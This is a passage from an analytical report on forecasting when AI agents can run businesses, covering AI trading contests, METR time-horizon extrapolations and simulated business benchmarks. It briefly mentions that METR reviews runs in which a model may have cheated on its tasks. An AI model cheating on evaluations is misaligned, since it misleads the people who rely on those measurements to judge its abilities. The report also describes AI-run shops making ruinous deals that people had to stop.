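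One such contest would not be enough to tell which team was better. If each team could expect about 17 donors, two equally good teams would differ by six or more donors about a third of the time by chance. AI Digest would need to run several contests or find a much larger audience.

In the meantime, researchers could compare the existing campaigns more fairly by dividing each team's fundraising total by the hours it spent addressing people who could donate, rather than by all the hours the Village was running. They could work out those hours from AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains the agents' messages, actions and memories from more than a year. The dataset also includes a dated log of changes to the scaffolding, which AI Digest asks researchers to read before they compare behaviour over time.

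## Judging profits from AI trading with real money

A trading agent needs no donors, customers, staff or suppliers. It sends an order to an exchange, another trader takes the other side, and the exchange updates the agent's balance. Bot checks kept Saul out of a support forum, but some cryptocurrency exchanges accept orders from software at any hour. Trading is therefore the easiest way for an agent to receive income, but also the hardest in which to prove skill, because a trader can easily gain or lose 20% in two weeks regardless of skill.

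*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of investment agents in cryptocurrency markets, found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades but needs its user's approval, so any profit is partly the user's work. In the contests below, the models placed their own trades.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI research lab Nof1. On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies for 17 days. These contracts let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin, and they allow leverage, meaning a position larger than the money behind it. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices and its account details every two or three minutes, with no news, and replied with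 an order.

In Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model had four $10,000 accounts, each with different instructions. One set of instructions had no extra constraints, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the model its rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage.

| Model family | Season 1, final balance | Season 1.5, average balance |
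|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3 Max, $12,231 | Qwen3 Max, $5,953 |
| DeepSeek | v3.1, $10,489 | v3.1, $5,940 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5, $5,799 | – |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, $5,445 | – |
| Grok | Grok 4, $4,208 | Grok 4.20, $11,139 |
| GPT | GPT-5, $4,126 | GPT-5.1, $8,912 |
| Kimi | Did not enter | K2 Thinking, $6,382 |

The season 1 balances come from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) lists the same two winners but reports a 31% loss for Claude instead of 42%, and nearly swaps the losses of Grok and Gemini. In both sets of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30%, and four of them lost money.

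The season 1.5 balances are less reliable because Aigazine took them shortly after the official close and covered only five of the eight models. The overall result is clearer. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the accounts lost about a third of their money and that only six of the 32 finished in profit. Grok 4.20 had four of those six, with returns of 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%, according to Aigazine.

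An idle account is a crude benchmark. If technology shares rose during those two weeks, an agent could have earned as much as Grok just by buying them with leverage. Sina notes that season 1 had no bitcoin benchmark either, and that Nof1 plans to add buy-and-hold accounts to later contests.

### How much luck can do in two weeks

Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns, usually over a year. About two-thirds of outcomes normally fall within one standard deviation of the average. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. For a cryptocurrency with 60% annual volatility, two weeks of holding gives:

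60% × √(2/52) ≈ 12%

Fivefold leverage multiplies every gain and loss by five, which raises the standard deviation to about 60%. All the season 1 returns, from a 59% loss to a 22% gain, are within one standard deviation of zero. This is only a rough guide to how much luck was involved, because the models didn't always hold fivefold positions and Qwen spent much of the season out of the market.

One of Claude's trades shows how quickly leverage can change an account's value. On 19 October Claude had about $10,260 and bought roughly $67,000 of bitcoin. By the next morning the price had risen 2.6%, which earned $1,756, or 17% of the whole account. Claude was then up 23% after little more than two days, a bigger gain than the eventual winner's, but it finished down 42%.

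Other standings were just as unstable. At one point in the season DeepSeek was up 46% and GPT-5 was down 75%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. From then until the close, DeepSeek, which finished second, lost about 28%, and GPT-5, which finished last, gained about 65%. A contest covering only those days would have ranked GPT-5 far ahead of DeepSeek.

Leverage also makes most traders lose, even on fair bets. Someone who loses half their money and then gains 50% has only 75% of what they started with. Suppose many agents keep fivefold leverage for two weeks on an asset with 60% annual volatility that neither rises nor falls on average. Their average return is zero because a few large gains balance many losses, but the median agent loses about 16% and only about 38% make a profit.

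Trading contests tend to produce one impressive winner and many losers, whether or not any model has skill. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, tracked 11 trading arenas and found that every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

### How long it takes to prove skill

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average annual return, after subtracting the interest on a safe deposit, divided by its annual volatility. A strategy that earns on average 20 percentage points more per year than the deposit, with 20% volatility, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers.

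The longer a strategy runs, the more precisely its average return can be measured. After T years, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is the volatility divided by √T. So:

average return ÷ standard error = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers often ask for a result at least two standard errors above zero, which an unskilled trader would reach only about 2% of the time. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to meet this standard, because the ratio times the square root of the number of years has to equal 2. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years. To meet the standard in Alpha Arena's 17 days, a strategy would need a ratio above 9.

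More leverage doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck, because it raises return and volatility by the same proportion. A single unskilled agent has about a 2% chance of passing the test by luck, but if eight trade independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%.

In the four years needed to prove an agent's skill, its developer would also replace the underlying model several times. Making many small, unrelated bets is a quicker test because their errors cancel out, which reduces volatility.

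### Prediction markets

Prediction markets seem well suited to this because they offer bets on events ranging from elections to tomorrow's temperature. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could not borrow or put more than 15% of an account into one market. For the last four weeks, they also traded on a second exchange, Polymarket.

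| Model | Kalshi, to 14 February | Kalshi, after 14 February | Kalshi, all 57 days | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

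(The third column is calculated from the second and fourth.)

All six models lost money on Kalshi over 2,916 trades without leverage, which is stronger evidence of poor trading than anything in Alpha Arena. Part of the loss is the cost of trading, since an agent that buys a contract at 50 cents and can sell it for only 48 immediately loses 4%. But the bets were less varied than you might expect from so many trades. Weather made up at least 71% of each model's settled positions, and Grok 4.20 lost 9% in one afternoon when several related bets went wrong together.

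On Polymarket, the model that never traded performed best. Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets there and still lost money. A win rate means little without the prices paid, because a trader who wins 71% of the time loses money if each contract costs 80 cents and pays $1 when it wins.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four newer models with simulated money. Their returns ranged from −10.1% to +6.0%, but over only three days.

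### Thousands of copies of one model

DX Terminal Pro, run by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' research group, came closer to a large sample. The public funded 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen model, which traded 12 meme coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. Owners chose settings such as risk and trade size and could write instructions, so the agents had some human direction. The group's paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), reports that 16.2% of the accounts made a profit and the median account kept about 49 cents of each dollar. Together, owners withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably lost much less than the typical one.

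The exchange charged 2.3% per trade, or about 4.5% to buy a coin and sell it again. Fifteen such round trips would halve an account even if prices never moved.

More than 560 owners could still have truthfully reported a profit from an AI trader. The 87 owners who used only the settings and never chatted with their agent did best, with 41% making money. These owners may have differed from the others in ways besides leaving the agent alone, and those differences could explain their results. The research group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), describes such comparisons as observational.

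From June to August 2026 the same group ran a second set of agents, mostly with simulated money. In one of the few direct comparisons with people, the agents did clearly worse. In one week, 15% of the active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour better traders.

### Whether the winners kept winning

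The top models in Alpha Arena's first season did badly in the next, whereas skilled traders should tend to keep doing well. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek v3.1 took the top two places in season 1, then each lost about 40% in season 1.5. Grok and GPT came last in season 1, but newer versions of both took the top two places in season 1.5 among the models with known results. The market, the instructions and some of the models had changed between seasons, so this doesn't prove that season 1 was pure luck.

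Grok 4.20 is the best candidate for a skilled trader. All four of its accounts in season 1.5 made a profit, while only two of the other 28 did. If the six profitable accounts had been scattered at random among the 32, the chance that some model would have all four of its accounts among them would be about 1 in 300. However, Grok's accounts traded the same shares in the same two weeks, so their results were not independent. A version of Grok 4.20 then led the first part of Prediction Arena and was up 15.5% on 6 February, but it ended the contest down 20%.

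The ranking in Prediction Arena nearly reversed at the halfway point. The two worst models before 14 February lost the least afterwards, and the rank correlation between the two periods is about −0.8, where −1 would be an exact reversal. With only six models, that could be chance, but it counts against Zhang and colleagues' view that systematic differences rather than luck explain the spread of returns. They found that the models' accuracy ranking over all 57 days closely matched the ranking from the first part, but some agreement is inevitable because the full period includes the first part.

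HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a forex trial that began in April 2026, in which ten models started with $100,000 each, possibly in simulated accounts. After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus was up 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 was down 15.1%. Kimi and Seed also gained, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost. Across three contests, Qwen models have come first, done badly and come first again, with a newer model the third time.

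Barton and colleagues' larger sample supports the same conclusion. In their second set of agents, an agent's ranking in one period had almost no correlation with its ranking in the next (0.018). Agents with identical settings that started 15 minutes apart got quite different results, such as a loss of $88 and a gain of $21. The researchers also gave three leading models 416 situations recorded from real trading and could not tell which model made better decisions. Forecasters therefore have little reason to expect the next generation of models to trade profitably just because it scores better on other tasks.

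Two benchmarks are more favourable. In *StockBench* (2025), which used no real money, most models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding shares over four months, and several made more than 2%. Their worst declines were also slightly smaller, but keeping a tenth of the money in cash would have had a similar effect. In *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), agents often beat buying and holding. But one trading program gained 21.9% on Tesla shares with Gemini 2.0 Flash and lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1, and no model won consistently.

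### Why a good trader might be a bad shopkeeper

An agent that traded profitably for four years would have shown that it can find mispriced assets and control its risks, but not that it can find customers, which is where most of the agents running online businesses failed. An exchange supplies a buyer for almost anything at some price, whereas Luna had to guess what people on Union Street would want. A trader also doesn't have to manage staff, chase suppliers or pay refunds. In Alpha Arena, the models didn't need to remember their earlier decisions, because Nof1 sent them their open positions each time they had to make a new one.

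Failure at trading is equally weak evidence about whether an AI agent can run a shop. A shop can make a steady profit without outdoing every other shop, but a trader has to beat the market, which most professional fund managers also fail to do.

Trading profits, like those of any other business, should be counted after all costs. In Barton and colleagues' replay, inference cost about 2 cents per decision for a Qwen model and 49 cents for Claude Fable 5. An agent that decides every two and a half minutes for 17 days makes about 9,800 decisions, which would cost roughly $190 at Qwen's price and $4,800 at Claude's. The higher figure is more than twice the $2,231 profit with which Qwen won season 1.

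The public record may not include the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on a personal blog that when AI trading strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because anyone with a profitable strategy has good reason to hide it. These contests also don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Azhang, who has run two such contests, said in spring 2026 that giving a language model money and letting it trade alone was "not a thing yet".

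An agent may not need skill to gain income it controls, though, since it could spend lucky winnings as freely as a skilled agent could spend its profits. If thousands of agents each had sole control of a funded wallet, some would multiply their money by chance, just as one gambler in ten would pass Suleyman's test.

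## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete

The field experiments are too few and too different from one another to extrapolate from, so forecasters usually use other trends. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and tracks the length of tasks they can complete. That length has doubled every few months for years. If the trend continues, AI agents will be able to complete a month of skilled work in 2027 or 2028, at least half the time. It is much less clear when they will be able to run a profitable business.

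### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using a probability of 50%.

METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that is less affected by one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

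METR then connects a model to scaffolding and runs it six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and people review any run in which the model may have cheated.

Models generally fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. It uses a logistic curve, an S shape that falls from nearly 100% success to nearly 0%, and plots it against the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling of length is an equal step. The curve has this form:

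chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. On the forum LessWrong, the user tdko gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

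A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. We therefore can't infer Mona's horizon from the months it has spent managing the Stockholm café. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a task that takes a person two hours.

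### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but more recent growth looked much faster, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

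Some of that speed came from the new tasks. The same two doubling times were 165 and 109 days with the old set, so changing the tasks shortened both by about a fifth. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper.

Other measures of AI capability also sped up, though. Epoch AI examined four, including METR's, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, seemed to be responsible. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 105 days. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies presumably couldn't keep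 expanding it so quickly.

There was little sign of a slowdown by autumn. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

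The assessment is weaker evidence for a general trend than for Anthropic's own progress, because the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, by a naive extrapolation, AI would fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. In that case, every date below would be too late.

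### From 16 hours to a working year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, according to an analysis by METR (2026), and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. Sixteen hours is therefore a reasonable starting point for spring 2026, though it reflects the limits of METR's tasks as much as the model's ability.

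The number of doublings needed to reach a longer task is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths:

working month (167 hours): log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

working year (2,000 hours): log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings

Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from 8 May 2026 gives the dates below.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
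| 89 days | METR's revised tasks, models since 2024 | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 105 days | Tenfold growth a year | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's revised tasks, models since 2023 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | April 2028 | Mid-2030 |

METR's analysis found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves the starting point uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. That is one doubling, so at the 105-day pace it moves every date by only three and a half months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

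The choice between a recent trend and a long one matters much more, because it shifts the date when AI can complete tasks that take a working year by over two years. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, although the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her revised view is some reason to favour the faster trends, at least for the next year.

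If Anthropic's acceleration carried over fully to time horizons, the 89-day doubling time would shrink to about 47 days. Anthropic's best model would then have reached a time horizon of one working month in October 2026 and would reach one working year around the end of March 2027. This is speculative, because METR measured the acceleration on an index of many benchmarks and nobody has shown that horizons speed up in proportion. A forecaster who accepts it should expect agents with month-long horizons to be on sale already, and can check whether they behave like competent managers.

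### What a 50% chance leaves out

All these dates are for tasks that the agent fails half the time, and few owners would give a month's work to a manager who had a 50% chance of ruining it.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one for higher success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, however long it has been working. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

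chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Rearranged, the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is:

t = h × ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ ln 2

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the agent can complete tasks of about 5 hours with 80% success, 2 hours 26 minutes with 90% success, and about 14 minutes with 99% success.

If the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR thinks likely, it would grow from 14 minutes to an eight-hour working day in about 5.1 doublings. It would get there in October 2027 if it doubles every 105 days, or in spring 2029 if it doubles every seven months. So by the time an agent can complete a month-long task with 50% reliability, it would still not be able to complete a day-long task with 99% reliability.

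Ord's model doesn't fit recent data very well. METR's measurements at 80% are well below the model's predictions, and the gap is wider for later AI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

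The reason seems to be that agents fail at particular tasks more than they fail at random moments. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a single constant failure rate, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. This matters to a business owner because retrying helps with random failures but not with a job the agent always fails at.

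METR's logistic curve allows for such differences between tasks, and its predictions for very short and very long tasks are quite different from those of Ord's model. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply that b, the steepness of the curve, is about 0.6. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the same steepness would have a 99% horizon of under half a minute, compared with 14 minutes in Ord's model. But it would complete a month-long task about 20% of the time, compared with 1 time in 1,400 in Ord's model.

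Neither curve is trustworthy that far out. METR has no month-long tasks, and it declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. The 14-minute figure is best taken as a rough illustration of how much a 50% horizon can overstate what an agent does reliably. Forecasters who require high reliability need direct measurements of it.

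A fixed success rate may also be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's actual reliability on tasks of each length, because people also fail more often on long tasks. METR gives its human failure rates little weight because, it says, the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. The argument has some force for business, where many human owners fail, but it applies better to founding a company than to routine jobs such as paying a supplier, which people almost always get right.

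### Shorter horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a person or an agent can start them without knowing anything about the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how well agents do the research of OpenAI's own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

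Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index and compared them with OpenAI's internal figures for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, Naam's method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes.

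A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work started that far behind METR's but grew as fast, every date in the table of extrapolations would be about 17 months later with a doubling time of 105 days, or almost three years later with a doubling time of seven months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, which would make the delay longer.

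The exact ratio is doubtful because it relies on a conversion between two measures. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff set may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But the direction agrees with other evidence. None of the six models in Hong's tests at Epoch AI met the standard for an employee. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

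### Why a business is not one long task

Under METR's definition of task length, we can't treat a year of running a shop as a 2,000-hour task and look up when AI is projected to be able to do it. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. Much of shopkeeping is similar, since answering a customer or reordering milk takes minutes and one such job barely depends on the next.

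An agent may therefore not need a horizon near 2,000 hours to run a simple shop for a year. It needs to do short jobs very reliably and handle the few things that build up over months, such as a reputation or a sense of what the neighbourhood buys. Handling these differs from a long programming task in several ways.

METR gives its agents clear instructions and an automatic test of success, but Luna's instruction to make a profit was vague and left open what to sell, to whom and at what price. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

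Feedback is also slow. A programmer's agent can run a test and see the error within seconds, whereas Luna waited weeks to learn that few people wanted its candles, and even then the sales figures didn't show why. Slow feedback affects how quickly agents improve as well as how well they work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. As Newsroom America notes, developers find it harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Reinforcement learning, the main cause of the fast growth in time horizons, may therefore improve commercial judgment much less.

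People react to what a business does, whereas a software bug stays the same while an agent works on it. When Anthropic's employees noticed that Claudius gave discounts, they asked for more of them. Competitors can copy a successful product or undercut its price, and they may soon have agents of their own.

A business can survive many mistakes, which works in the agent's favour. In Ord's model a single failure ends the task, but a shop that orders too much bread on Monday can order less on Tuesday. If the agent caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors before they did lasting damage, its effective failure rate would fall to a tenth of what it was, and its horizon at every success rate would become ten times as long. The horizon at 99% success would rise from 14 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes, which would otherwise take almost a year of progress at 105 days per doubling.

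The agents in the field experiments have been poor at fixing their own mistakes. Claudius went back to offering discounts within days of agreeing to abolish them, and Mona kept getting the bread order wrong. People fixed many of the other errors. Experimenters rarely report how often an agent corrects itself, though forecasters could learn a good deal from it.

### Trends in simulated businesses

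Simulations test the ability to run a business more directly than programming tasks do, because the agent has to set prices and manage money over a long period. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the simulated year in *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $9,619. That is about 15% of what a strong human strategy could reach, which Andon Labs thinks is about $63,000, according to Epoch AI.

The balance would have to double about 2.7 times to close that gap. This should not be converted into a date as if the balance were a time horizon, because a vending machine has a limited number of customers and scores must flatten as agents approach the best possible strategy. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what a good strategy would earn, not a result from human players.

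*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a rival simulation that uses fixed rules instead of an AI supplier, is a harder test. In it, 16 models ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and it has to use sales records and social media to work out what customers want. Income often arrives weeks after the spending that produced it. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a company that runs out of money goes bankrupt.

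Each model had three attempts. Comparing models from the same family shows how results changed with newer versions.

| Model family | Earlier model: best result | Bankruptcies | Later model: best result | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5: $33,260 | 2 of 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.7: $70,620 | 1 of 3 | Opus 4.8: $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6: $38,166 | 1 of 3 | Sonnet 5: $64,459 | 1 of 3 |
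| Gemini Flash | Gemini 3 Flash: $0 | 3 of 3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: $75,126 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM | GLM 5.1: $0 | 3 of 3 | GLM 5.2: $54,327 | 2 of 3 |

In every family, the later model's best run beat the earlier model's, and GPT's best result rose about 340-fold. Claude Fable 5 had the highest result, $12.6 million. But only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with, and each of them also went bankrupt at least once. In the GPT and Claude families, the best result improved between versions while the number of bankruptcies stayed the same. Three attempts are too few to measure a bankruptcy rate, but the pattern suggests that a model's best result can improve much faster than its reliability.

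A simple program with no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent demand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program and reported the best one, while an agent had to learn about the market as it went along. Still, the result shows that a steady plan could make money in this market, and that the agents' more elaborate analysis didn't make up for their errors.

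The simulation also suggests that running a business for less time is not necessarily easier. When Chen and colleagues cut the period to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with. In METR's tests, a task a tenth as long is usually much easier, but a new company spends money before it earns any, so a shorter run may end before the company recovers what it spent.

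Final cash can also be a misleading measure of management. In its best run, Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then lost all of it midway through the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol gradually wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. That can be a good way to maximise cash on day 500, but it leaves the owner with a company that has no customers. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week, which is closer to what people usually mean by running a business.

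Scaffolding also mattered a great deal here. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in a minimal program that cleared the record each simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a file of notes. Chen and colleagues suspected the tools' instructions focused too much on software engineering. A jump in simulated profit may therefore come from better scaffolding, which may also have raised profit in Anthropic's office shop.

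### Checking the trends against real businesses

When MMM-Bench opened on 30 November 2026, a leading model would have had a 50% horizon of about 31 hours on the seven-month trend or 62 hours on the 105-day trend. Both are well above 16 hours, the most METR could measure in May. Yet all 15 businesses in the MMM-Bench trial lost money within 77 hours.

This doesn't refute METR's trend, which was not a forecast of profits, and few human founders would have broken even in three days. The difference between models of similar ability is more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's general capability index, yet under the same rules Fable made 11 sales and Astra made none. Anyone who had seen only their scores would have predicted similar results. Astra's caution mattered more than any difference in how long a programming task each model could complete.

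The charity fundraisers are an even clearer warning against extrapolating from task length. METR's revised estimate of the time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did most of the useful work in 2025, is one hour. Opus 4.6, on the 2026 team, has a horizon of about 12 hours, yet donations fell by three-quarters between the two years. The loss of novelty and the stricter rules probably explain much of the fall, and a graph of task lengths leaves out such influences.

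No experiment supports the assumption that revenue per dollar spent doubles whenever the time horizon does. If it held, Fable's successors would need about 1.3 doublings to break even before inference costs, since Fable took in 41 cents per dollar. With a doubling every 105 days, they would get there in April 2027.

Andon Labs could test that assumption by repeating MMM-Bench with each new model generation, using the same rules and budget. Including an older model each time would help reveal changes in the market. If revenue per dollar spent rose along with time horizons over three or four generations, METR's trend would be a reasonable guide to when agents can run businesses. If it stayed flat while horizons kept doubling, forecasters would have good reason to stop using the length of programming tasks to predict when AI can run businesses.

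## Setting a reliability standard for rare, large losses

A success rate counts every failure equally, but a late delivery may do an owner little harm, while the owner may never recover from one very bad sale. A tail loss is a rare loss large enough to wipe out many days of ordinary profit. AI shopkeepers have come close to several tail losses, and people intervened to prevent most of them.

### Three bad deals at the vending machines

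The worst deals that Andon Labs described in August 2025 would have bankrupted a vending machine business many times over, but none of them clearly cost any cash.

Two of the three happened during the $1 "happy hour" that Claude Sonnet 4 announced. The agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer called Ben asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the shop apparently received nothing and still owed about $49,000 in goods. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss but doesn't report whether it honoured the credit. Store credit costs a shop money only when a customer spends it, and Andon Labs' seven machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods in total, so the business would have run out of money long before Ben could spend all his credit.

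Customers also ordered special items at the $1 price. The agent estimated that these goods would cost $493,345 and bring in $40. The estimate may be wrong, since the agent called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection" in the same message. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

The third deal was the $5 MacBook scheme, which cost nothing because the human check on purchases stopped it.

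| Deal | Loss on paper | What prevented it | Confirmed cash loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 | About $49,000 | Not reported | None |
| $1 happy hour orders | About $493,000 | A person's question, then cancellation | None |
| MacBooks for $5 | No total published | Human approval step | None |

People prevented at least two of these losses, so recording the losses as zero would not show that the agents were safe to leave alone. It would also be wrong to add the losses up and report that agents lost half a million dollars.

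### How rare a large loss must be

Suppose a shop earns $50 on an ordinary day and a bad error costs $10,000. If p is the chance of a bad error on any given day, then:

average daily profit = $50 − p × $10,000

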